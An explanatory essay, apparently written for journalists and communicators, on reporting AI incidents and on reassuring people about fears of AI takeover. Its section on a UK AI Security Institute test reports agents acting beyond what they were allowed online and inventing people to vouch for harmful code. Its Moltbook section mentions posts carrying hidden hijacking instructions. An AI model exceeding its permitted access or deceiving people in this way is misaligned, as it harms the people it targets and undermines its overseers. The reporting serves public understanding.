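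Reporters covering Moltbook needed to ask who had set the agents' goals. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the configuration files that give each agent its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners leave their agents much more latitude than others. The site's security was also so poor that people could post directly as any agent. A researcher traced three widely shared screenshots about private communication. Two led to the accounts of people who were marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

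Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by studying the timing of their posts. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so a person who prompts an agent to post immediately makes its posting less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours but scores about 1.3. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

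Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5 and 55% scored above 1. Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six viral themes, and none of these posts came from a clearly regular account. Four of the themes showed signs of human origin, one matched a suggestion in the site's own instructions, and the evidence on the sixth, the "secret language", was mixed.

This is suggestive but not proof. An agent could post irregularly because its owner's laptop was asleep, and one that posts regularly could be following a person's script. Li's main check on the method is also unreliable, because Li gives contradictory accounts of the result. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and every agent then had to log in again. In one passage, Li reports that accounts under human influence returned first, because agents running by themselves had to wait for their owners to notice.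 In another, Li says the regular agents returned before the human-influenced accounts because they needed no help.

Some debunkers also overstated their claims. Business Today (2026) repeated *MIT Technology Review*'s unqualified claim that a human pretending to be a bot had written one of the most famous posts. If the only evidence is that an account belongs to a marketer, we can't tell whether the marketer or the agent wrote the post.

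Few of the posts were hostile, so it matters less who wrote them. Li found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts made before the shutdown. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) treated the posts as the agents' own work and still found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment.

Kahn's article appeared in *Fortune* on 3 February, less than a week after the site opened. Three days later, *Fortune* published an Associated Press story, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), under a headline about the agents plotting "to overthrow humans". So *Fortune* repeated the takeover claim after publishing Kahn's correction of it. The alarm also drew attention away from a real danger that Kahn describes, which a reporter who dismissed Moltbook as theatre would have missed too. About 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack other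 people's agents, and an unsecured database exposed private messages and 35,000 email addresses.

### A real case: the UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the hacking test, published its findings on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) answers most of the seven questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Test or real use? | A test on simulated networks, but with access to the live internet, so the agents could reach real people. |
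| Who set the goal? | AISI asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge. Nobody told them to deceive anyone. |
| Which safeguards were off? | The developers' filters against hacking. AISI had also allowed internet access on purpose and wasn't watching the runs live. |
| How many runs? | 122, of which 10 (8.2%) contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. |
| What harm followed? | None that AISI has found, though some actions had "a limited real-world effect". |
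| Who checked it? | AISI itself, with some confirmation from GitHub, the site where much of the activity took place. AISI planned an independent review by METR. |
| What is unknown? | Whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

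The 8.2% figure is an average over seven models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they weren't 19 separate incidents. Some agents also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Because the runs influenced one another, the usual margin of error for 10 out of 122 runs would be misleading.

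A writer who wanted a smaller number could cite Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation, or about one per 47,000 tests. But Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet access, so few of those agents can have had the chance to reach anyone, whereas AISI had given its agents access. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a public product would do such things.

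AISI says that nobody had specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. But according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI said its model's two actions had involved using the internet in ways the instructions forbade. The two statements may refer to different agents. Reporters could ask whether they do, because breaking a rule is more worrying than doing something nobody thought to prohibit. Daily Sabah also quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, as saying that Mythos acted with "apparent awareness" that its target was a real person. AISI considers it an open question whether Mythos was aware of this, and an article that includes Yoon's view should mention that.

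### Three headlines

The headlines below are invented, and each could be defended word by word.

| Headline | What it omits |
|---|---|
| **Alarming:** "Rogue AI agents target real people in government test" | The testers had allowed internet access and switched off filters. In 112 of the 122 runs, nothing of the kind happened. The attempts failed. |
| **Dismissive:** "AI agents cause no known harm in UK safety test" | Agents acted against real people and organisations. One used deception that nobody had asked for, and a person had to spot it. |
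| **Accurate:** "AI agents went beyond their task online in 10 of 122 UK tests with safety filters off" | What the agents did, that nearly all the actions came from one model, and that AISI found no harm. |

Even the accurate headline leaves things out, but they are unlikely to give readers a badly wrong idea, and the opening paragraph can supply them:

> The UK's AI Security Institute has said that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet during hacking tests in July. Nearly all involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a software developer to accept harmful code, but the developer refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off filters that the public versions have. It has found no real-world harm, but said that several of the attempts came close to succeeding.

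Real headlines about the test varied nearly as much as the invented ones. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree when tested* (Moon, 2026) makes behavior seen in 10 of 122 runs sound typical. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) understates the problem, which was that the agents' actions reached people outside the lab. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) is sober and correct, but without the number of runs a reader can't tell whether 19 is a lot.

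One of the more useful reports, Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), came almost three weeks later. Midway through, it included the question "Did the AI escape?", answered "No", and explained why. It also said that the AI systems readers use hadn't suddenly started attacking people. A frightened reader probably wants to know both things first.

### How the news usually covers AI

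Researchers who have examined large numbers of articles generally find that coverage of AI is less sensational than these three false alarms might suggest, and some of it is flattering.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), studied *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Tsai and Su Yeon Cho, in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), analysed 399 articles from five newspapers, published between 2009 and 2018. Benefits came up more often than risks, but journalists discussed the risks more specifically.

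In Britain, the main problem seemed to be dependence on companies. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the people quoted or cited came from industry.

News coverage may have become gloomier after ChatGPT appeared. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins looked at 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found impending danger among the main themes. But they studied only headlines, and many AI researchers were issuing warnings at the time that journalists could hardly ignore.

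These findings are compatible with the false alarms. The Facebook panic of 2017 falls within the period that Chuan and her colleagues studied, but a few wild stories barely change a decade's average. They may still be the ones that people remember and share. Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. A researcher would count a careful report of the UK test as negative and a reprinted press release as positive. All four studies are too old to show how well journalists covered the incidents of 2026.

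### Pictures and other pitfalls

A picture can reintroduce an error that the text avoids. Misbar noticed that posts about Facebook's chatbots often came with photographs of scary-looking robots, although the chatbots were text programs with no bodies. PC Gamer illustrated its drone story with a real military drone, which had nothing to do with Hamilton's thought experiment.

Better Images of AI, a nonprofit project that began in 2021, offers a free library of alternative images. Its guide advises against humanoid robots, glowing blue brains, streams of falling code and imitations of Michelangelo in which a robot hand reaches for a human one. It recommends pictures of the technology's actual components, the places people use it and the people who do the work behind it. For a story about the UK test, an editor could show a developer reviewing code, since the worst attempt ended with a developer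 doing that. As with verbs, the reason to choose a better picture is accuracy, whether or not it calms readers.

*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in 2022, also lists suggestive pictures as a pitfall. They based the list on more than 50 articles in five well-known publications. Most of the pitfalls make AI look more capable than it is, for example by comparing it loosely with human intelligence, reporting performance figures without their uncertainty, or confining its limitations to a "sceptics say" paragraph. Kapoor and Narayanan were thinking mainly of hype about products, but the same habits distort reports of incidents by exaggerating what the AI can do and therefore how dangerous it is.

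The warning against treating company spokespeople as neutral matters most when a company has a reason to play an incident down. After the UK test, Anthropic thanked AISI and said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents. That is reasonable, since AISI agrees that its own set-up contributed, but it also moves the discussion from how Anthropic's model behaved to how other people tested it. A reporter who prints the statement should also report that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's model, and that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

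## Deciding how far to reassure, and who should speak

A speaker can safely reassure people about a fear that the evidence contradicts, as long as they also say what the reassurance depends on. The British government often left out those conditions when it told the public in the 1990s that beef was safe, and people felt betrayed when the message changed. AI companies know the most about the systems people fear, but the public trusts them even less than it trusted that government. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

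### Why some risks frighten people more than others

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and other psychologists asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each one killed in a year, but the students' didn't, so the students must have been judging something besides the death toll.

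*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two groups of qualities that affect how people react to hazards. The first, dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and put some people at risk for the benefit of others. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity helped to explain how they reacted to accidents. A train crash that kills several people causes little alarm beyond the victims' families because people understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm many more people because it suggests that worse may follow.

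AI takeover has nearly all of these qualities, so it is unsurprising that people fear it. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 injured nobody, but it was the kind of accident that people treat as a warning sign. Slovic compared average ratings of different hazards and did not track how one person's fear changes as they learn more, so his results don't show that making AI more familiar would calm any particular person.

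A communicator also can't correct the public by citing deaths in an average year, the measure of risk experts usually use. For AI takeover that number is zero, and it would stay at zero until the first one. Even when experts and the public agree on the number, they can disagree about the risk, because the public may give more weight to a possible catastrophe. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) treats that weight as a question of public policy, which scientists can't settle for everyone else.

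### Why good numbers don't persuade

Fischhoff describes how industries with a risk problem tend to learn the same lessons in the same order. Their experts first assume that they only have to get the numbers right and don't need to talk to anyone. When people become suspicious of the silence, the experts release the numbers, which confuse people. They then try explaining the numbers, comparing the risk with ones people already accept, pointing out the benefits and being polite. Eventually they ask the public to help make the decisions. Each step helps, but none is enough without the others. Fischhoff calls his account speculative because nobody had systematically documented the history.

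Comparing AI with familiar risks is the most tempting mistake for someone trying to calm a fear of it. A speaker might say, "You took a bigger risk driving here tonight." Fischhoff objects that people don't accept risks in isolation from benefits. Driving got them to the talk, but they may not see what they gain from a more capable AI model. He quotes a guide for chemical plant managers, co-written by Slovic, which warned in capital letters that using its own table of risk comparisons could severely damage a manager's credibility. A more basic problem with AI takeover is that nobody knows its probability, so it can't be compared with the risk of driving.

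Fischhoff found little evidence that people who reject a small risk want no risk at all, as some critics of the public claim. People have no reason to accept even a small avoidable risk if it brings them no benefit.

He also advises communicators to work out which facts would change what people do. His colleague Jon Merz modelled the decision to have an operation on the main artery in the neck, and found that only a few of its many possible side effects should affect a patient's choice. Doctors should make sure patients understand those few, without hiding the others. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot needs to know what the chatbot can access and what it tends to get wrong. A survey of researchers' extinction estimates won't help with that decision, though it may help the parent decide how to vote.

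### The seesaw

Peter Sandman, a consultant who has advised US health officials on emergencies, thinks most organisations reassure far too much. In *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (Sandman, 2003), he argues that when people know a disaster is unlikely but would be terrible, they respond to an official who stresses how unlikely it is by thinking about how terrible it would be. Sandman compares this to a seesaw, on which the public takes whichever seat the official leaves empty.

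His best example comes from a US rule that made chemical plants tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have. Companies that called the accident too unlikely to worry about got into long arguments. Others showed a map of the poisonous cloud and kept talking about how many people it could kill. Someone in the audience would then ask whether such an accident was very unlikely, and within an hour most of the neighbours wanted the company to stop wasting their time.

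Sandman therefore advises officials to mention the worst case early, avoid calling anything "safe", and lean towards alarm when they don't know how serious a risk is, because saying "it's worse than we thought" later does more damage than saying "it's better than we thought". *Crisis Communication I* (Sandman and Lanard, 2004) recommends putting good news in a subordinate clause. During an outbreak, for example, an official might say that although there have been no new cases for more than two weeks, the danger may not be over. *Crisis Communication II* (Sandman and Lanard, 2004) adds that panic is rare, and that officials often mistake worry or distrust for it. *How to Reassure Without Over-Reassuring* (Sandman, 2004) warns officials who follow Sandman's advice to expect accusations of over-reacting.

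The advice against over-reassurance is sound for AI, but the advice to lean towards alarm isn't. Sandman's evidence is mostly his own experience as a consultant, and he admits that his views are at one end of the range in his field. The chemical companies could also leave their neighbours to reassure themselves, because the accident was very unlikely and everyone could see why. Nobody can show an audience that AI takeover is that unlikely. If a speaker describes human extinction at length and waits for someone to say that it will probably never happen, the audience may leave frightened.

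Deliberately exaggerating a risk also creates false beliefs, even if it protects the speaker's reputation. It is better to say how bad the outcome would be, how little anyone knows about its probability, and what people are doing about it. The seesaw doesn't describe people who are already certain of disaster, because they aren't ambivalent.

Sandman is more useful on statements that are true but misleading. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the plant's owner announced that the plant was "cooling according to design" while many things were going wrong. The company's PR director later explained that engineers design nuclear plants to cool even after serious mistakes. An AI company whose agents had broken out of a test could just as truthfully announce that "none of our public products malfunctioned". People who later learned the rest would rightly feel tricked.

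### British beef

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s. Scientists didn't know whether people could catch it from beef. In 1989 the government banned cow brains, spinal cords and other parts most likely to be infectious from human food, and for years afterwards it told people that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 it announced that people had probably caught a fatal disease from BSE.

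The judge Lord Phillips led a public inquiry into BSE. By the time it reported, more than 80 people had died or were dying, most of them young. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

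The BSE Inquiry found that some official statements had failed to explain that beef was safe only if everyone observed the precautions. People therefore concluded that BSE couldn't infect humans at all. The Telegraph quoted the inquiry's criticism of the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, who had called beef safe without adding that he thought so only because slaughterhouses were removing the dangerous parts.

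The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. According to the BSE Inquiry, nobody had told the people who carried out and enforced the precautions that human lives might depend on their work, and the widespread belief that BSE was harmless to humans affected how rigorously they did it. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), an MP pointed out that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health.

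The Independent reported that the BSE inquiry recommended that scientific advisers never water down their assessment of a risk for fear of alarming people. In its response, quoted in Farmers Weekly's *BSE report sparks openness pledge*, the government accepted that openness would earn it trust only if it was also ready to acknowledge uncertainty.

In May 2026, Anthropic said that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low "given our current mitigations". That reassurance depended on the mitigations, just as Acheson's depended on the ban on brains and spinal cords. A journalist who shortens it to "Anthropic says the risk is low" leaves out the condition, as Acheson did. Reassurance meant for the public can also reach engineers, who may take less notice of an alarm if they keep hearing that their agents can't get out of a test.

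But BSE was a known disease that was already killing cattle, and scientists could eventually count its human victims. AI takeover has no equivalent of the sick cows, and a laboratory break-in is much weaker evidence of what a future system might do. Some heads of AI companies have also warned publicly that their industry might cause a catastrophe, whereas British farmers and ministers wanted people to keep eating beef.

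In 2000 a team led by the epidemiologist Azra Ghani estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain would eventually get the human disease. About 180 have died so far. The government was wrong to imply that there was no risk, but someone who had announced 136,000 deaths as a fact would also have been wrong. Ghani's range was wide because the evidence was still poor, and it was honest to publish it.

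### L'Aquila

Small tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a national commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had alarmed people by predicting large earthquakes from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists consider unproven. Just before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that there was no danger. He said scientists had assured him that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. He also agreed when the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine.

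Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

De Bernardinis's argument was bad physics. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a whole magnitude smaller. The strongest tremor before the meeting had a magnitude of about 4.1, so it would have taken roughly 2,000 tremors of that size to release as much energy as the earthquake that followed. The scientists at the meeting were more careful. Enzo Boschi, a leading seismologist, gave an assessment that would have made a good public statement. He said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could absolutely rule it out.

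In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution had accused them of assessing the risk badly and giving people false comfort. Many people in the area used to spend the night outside after a tremor, and relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed in bed this time because of what the experts had said. Journalists around the world wrongly reported that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which no one can do. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

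De Bernardinis was trying to stop an unfounded fear, as communicators often are when they talk about AI. Giuliani couldn't know that an earthquake was coming, but De Bernardinis had no better reason to say that one wasn't. A speaker who answers "AI will kill everyone by 2030" with "it will never happen" makes the same mistake.

Seismologists can use centuries of Italian records to estimate how often large earthquakes occur there, but no such records exist for AI takeover. People in L'Aquila could also protect themselves by sleeping in their cars. No similar precaution protects one person from an AI takeover, so false comfort given to a general audience is less likely to lead to a listener's death. It can do more harm among people who make decisions about AI. A hospital manager who hears that AI agents always obey their instructions may let one change patients' records without anyone checking.

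### Whom people trust

Polls suggest that AI executives are about the worst people to reassure the public about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% had "not so much". Only 3% had a lot. Anthropic had asked a similar question in late 2025, in a YouGov survey of 51,993 people that it paid for. The result was unfavorable to AI companies, including Anthropic, with only 15% of respondents trusting them to make the right decisions about how to build and use the technology, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

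Americans trust scientists much more than the executives. Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Trust in journalists is almost as low as trust in the executives. In September 2025, 28% of Americans told Gallup they had at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly.

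| Whom people rated | What they were trusted to do | Share who trusted them | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Act in the public's interest | 76% | Pew, October 2024 |
| News media | Report fully, accurately and fairly | 28% | Gallup, September 2025 |
| Leaders of AI companies | Nothing specific | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| AI companies | Make the right decisions about AI | 15% | The Decoder, on Anthropic's survey of late 2025 |

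The questions differ too much for small gaps to be meaningful, so the table doesn't show that trust in AI companies rose from 15% to 24%. The gap between scientists and everyone else is too large to be explained by differences in wording. That gap may be smaller for scientists who work on AI, because many of them work for the companies people distrust. None of these polls measured whom people would believe about takeover.

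Trust also varies by political party. In the Pew survey, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had confidence in scientists, while 51% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans had confidence in the media. A university researcher is therefore a reasonable choice of speaker for a politically mixed audience. A newspaper column that tells readers not to worry will do little to reassure worried Republicans unless it gives them something they can check for themselves.

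An organiser can divide the questions among several speakers. An engineer from the company can say what a system has access to and how to switch it off, since outsiders can test those claims. Someone who doesn't depend on the company for money should address whether the risk is acceptable. Both should begin by saying who pays them. For a talk at a school or library, the best speaker may be a teacher or librarian people already know, with a researcher available for the difficult questions.

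### Who gains from calm and who gains from alarm

AI companies want customers and investors, and governments want growth, so both have reasons to play down the danger. Build American AI, a nonprofit connected to a political fund that AI investors and executives support, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in late 2025 to promote AI's benefits. Those benefits may be real, but an advert about new medicines doesn't address someone's worry about AI agents breaking into servers.

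President Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax. He wants American companies to stay ahead of China's and has promised not to "stifle" them. If he meant that the predictions of extinction are unproven, he was right. But "hoax" is the wrong word, because it suggests that nobody in the industry believes the warnings, and some researchers have given up their jobs over them.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press described this as an agreement to police themselves, and no law requires them to keep it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A speaker can tell a worried audience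 that the companies have promised outside audits, but saying that the government now ensures AI is safe, or that an auditor has already found it safe, would be misleading.

Alarm can also be profitable. Campaign groups raise money by describing a danger, authors sell books about it, and news sites get more readers from stories about extinction than from stories about software updates. A warning can also make a company look both powerful and responsible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that the probability of something bad happening was "very low" if people built AI in the right way, and "very high" if they didn't. He may well believe this, but it would also suit a company that sold itself as the one building AI in the right way.

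These interests don't make a claim false, but they are a reason to look harder at the evidence and to give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. An executive who admits that an agent got out of a test is more believable on that point than one who says it could never happen again. The same goes for a campaigner who tells supporters that a frightening story was wrong.

### Talking to one frightened person

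Therapists in the United States say more of their clients are bringing up AI. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who says clients outside the technology industry are anxious too, and that she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Such reports don't show how common the problem is. People who see a therapist aren't typical, and journalists who write about AI anxiety look for therapists who have noticed it.

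Many of these clients fear something other than takeover. Infobae, relaying a *Washington Post* article in Spanish, quotes Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association on people who fear losing their jobs, and with them their sense of purpose. Others fear that someone will copy their face and voice, or that they can no longer tell what is real.

The therapists' advice conflicts on whether to learn more about AI. Wright suggests trying a free chatbot or taking an introductory course. Justin Matthews, a therapist quoted by CBS News, warns people not to research AI out of fear, though he is happy for them to do so out of curiosity. Both could be right, since an hour with a chatbot may make it less mysterious to someone who has never used one, but someone who already reads about extinction late into the night doesn't need to read more.

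Matthews and his wife Jenny, also a therapist, recommend limiting AI news and concentrating on things a person can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, Jenny Matthews suggests that people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. Other therapists in Infobae's report recommend going outside, seeing friends and making things.

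One of them, the psychiatrist Tracy Foose, also tells discouraged clients how remarkable the human brain is and says that AI is only just learning to do what the brain does. This kind of comfort is riskier because it depends on machines being unable to do something, and the next model may be able to do it.

Research on health anxiety gives a good reason to be careful with reassurance. In a 1997 study, Mike Lucock and colleagues followed patients whose doctors had looked into their stomachs and told them nothing was seriously wrong. The most anxious patients felt better at first, but their worry returned within a day and was still there a year later. In 2013, Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton reviewed 14 trials with 3,828 patients who were tested for illnesses they were unlikely to have. The tests did little to reduce the patients' worry about illness or their general anxiety.

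Cognitive behavioural therapists think that repeated reassurance can keep this kind of anxiety going. The person feels relief, then notices a remaining doubt and asks again, so they never find out that they could have coped with the doubt. A chatbot could make this worse, because it will answer the same question at any hour, however often the person asks.

None of these studies was about fear of AI. A doctor can examine a patient's stomach and find nothing wrong, but no test can rule out a future AI takeover. If reassurance fades even after a clear test result, it will probably fade at least as fast without one. Therapy for health anxiety also teaches people to live with uncertainty, since no doctor can promise that they will never get ill. That part should suit fear of AI well, but it would need to be tested in a trial.

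A friend or relative can answer the question once, truthfully and in as much detail as the person wants. If the person asks the same question an hour later, a stronger promise won't help. The friend or relative could say, "I don't know any more than I did this morning, and I don't think another answer would make you feel better for long. Do you want to go for a walk?" If the person has stopped sleeping, working or making plans, they should see a doctor or therapist. Anyone who talks about ending their life needs urgent help, whatever the fear is about.

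### Reassure, admit uncertainty or warn

A speaker should reassure people when the evidence contradicts their fear, and state any conditions on that reassurance in the same sentence or the next one. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the speaker should say so and explain what would change their mind. When there is evidence of a danger, the speaker should warn people and tell them what they can do about it. The same person may need all three responses in one conversation, so the speaker should choose according to the question being asked. How frightened the person looks should affect only the tone.

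**"Is the chatbot on my phone plotting something while I'm asleep?"** This fear rests on a mistake about how chatbots work, so it calls for reassurance:

> No, the model behind it does nothing until someone or something runs it. The exception is if you've set up an agent to do jobs for you overnight. You can check for one in the app's settings and switch it off.

The last two sentences serve the same purpose as mentioning the ban on brains and spinal cords. Without them, the answer would become false as soon as the person turned on a new feature, and they might not believe the next answer.

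**"Will AI kill my children?"** Nobody can honestly answer yes or no, and a parent who asks this may be very upset. The speaker should give the uncertain answer kindly and without a lecture on surveys:

> I don't know, and nobody else does either. No AI system today is known to be able to take over, and people have managed to stop the ones that got out of hand. Some experts think a future system could kill everyone, and others think that's very unlikely. I want companies to prove they can control these systems before they build much stronger ones.

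The fourth sentence is the speaker's opinion, so speakers who have to stay neutral, such as civil servants, should leave it out. Speakers shouldn't add "so don't worry," because the evidence doesn't support it and the parent will probably notice.

**"Can I give an AI agent my company's passwords and leave it running over the weekend?"** The person asking may not be afraid at all, but here the evidence supports a warning:

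> I wouldn't. In tests, agents have used passwords and reached systems that nobody meant them to use. Most ordinary jobs will probably go fine, but you might not notice a mistake until Monday. I'd give it a separate account that can open only the files it needs, keep a backup, and make it ask you before it sends money or deletes anything.

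## Testing whether a message reduces unfounded fear

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment aimed at reducing people's fear of AI takeover. They have tested whether alarming headlines frighten people, whether a talk about extinction makes an audience expect extinction, and which dangers would get people to sign a petition. Citizens' panels have spent a weekend discussing AI and come away more positive about it, but they weren't discussing takeover. A communicator who wants to know whether a reassuring message works will have to test it, and measure more than fear, because a message can calm people by misinforming them.

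### Why a fall in fear is a poor measure

The quickest way to calm an audience may be to tell them something false, such as that AI agents can't do anything without a person's approval. A survey straight afterwards might well show that the message had reduced fear. The British government's statements that beef was safe would probably have done well in such a survey too, until March 1996, when the government announced a probable link between BSE in cattle and a fatal brain disease in people.

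A better measure is discernment, which is how much more people accept well-supported claims than unsupported ones. Suppose a survey asks about two alarming claims: that AI agents have broken into a company's servers without being told to, which the evidence supports, and that AI systems already govern us in secret, which it does not. The figures below are invented.

| | Accept the supported claim | Accept the unsupported claim | Average of the two | Discernment |
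|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| After message A | 50% | 40% | 45% | 10 points |
| After message B | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |

Message B's readers have dropped a false belief and kept a true one. Message A's readers have become more doubtful of anything frightening, including something that really happened, and are no better at telling the two claims apart. But A lowers the average by 20 points and B by only 10, so someone who measured only alarm would choose A.

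In misinformation research, real messages have had effects rather like those of message A. In 2024 Emma Hoes, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, and four colleagues published experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips on judging the news and news stories about misinformation all lowered belief in false claims, but they also made true claims less credible. That side effect doesn't always cancel the benefit. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues tested tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. The tips made readers more doubtful of mainstream headlines but reduced their belief in false headlines by more, so discernment improved. A report on a message should therefore give both acceptance figures as well as the gap between them.

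For a claim that the evidence leaves open, such as "AI will one day take over", it is better to ask people how sure they are, from 0 to 100, than to use either figure. A message reduces unfounded certainty if it moves someone from 100 to 60, and increases it if it moves someone from 5 to 0.

### What alarming headlines change

Critics often complain that warnings of AI takeover distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned each person to see five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or no headlines. Each headline came with a short lead text. Hoes and Gilardi had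 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing. They therefore set a stricter standard by adjusting their p-values, which measure how likely chance alone is to produce a result at least as large. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

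| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
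| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. Only the second experiment's result fits the critics' complaint. Concern fell by 0.42, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a tiny rise.

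So there is little reason to tell an audience that worrying about takeover will stop them caring about jobs. But critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna also worried that it would distract lawmakers, who have limited time. A survey that lets people rate every danger as high as they like doesn't test whether lawmakers get distracted.

The experiments are weaker evidence about fear of takeover than their size suggests. The "capability" question asked how likely it was that AI would cause something "or be capable of causing" it, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this may conflate likelihood and impact. After reading the headlines, someone could believe that AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi do not report in their text whether the headlines changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was within ten years.

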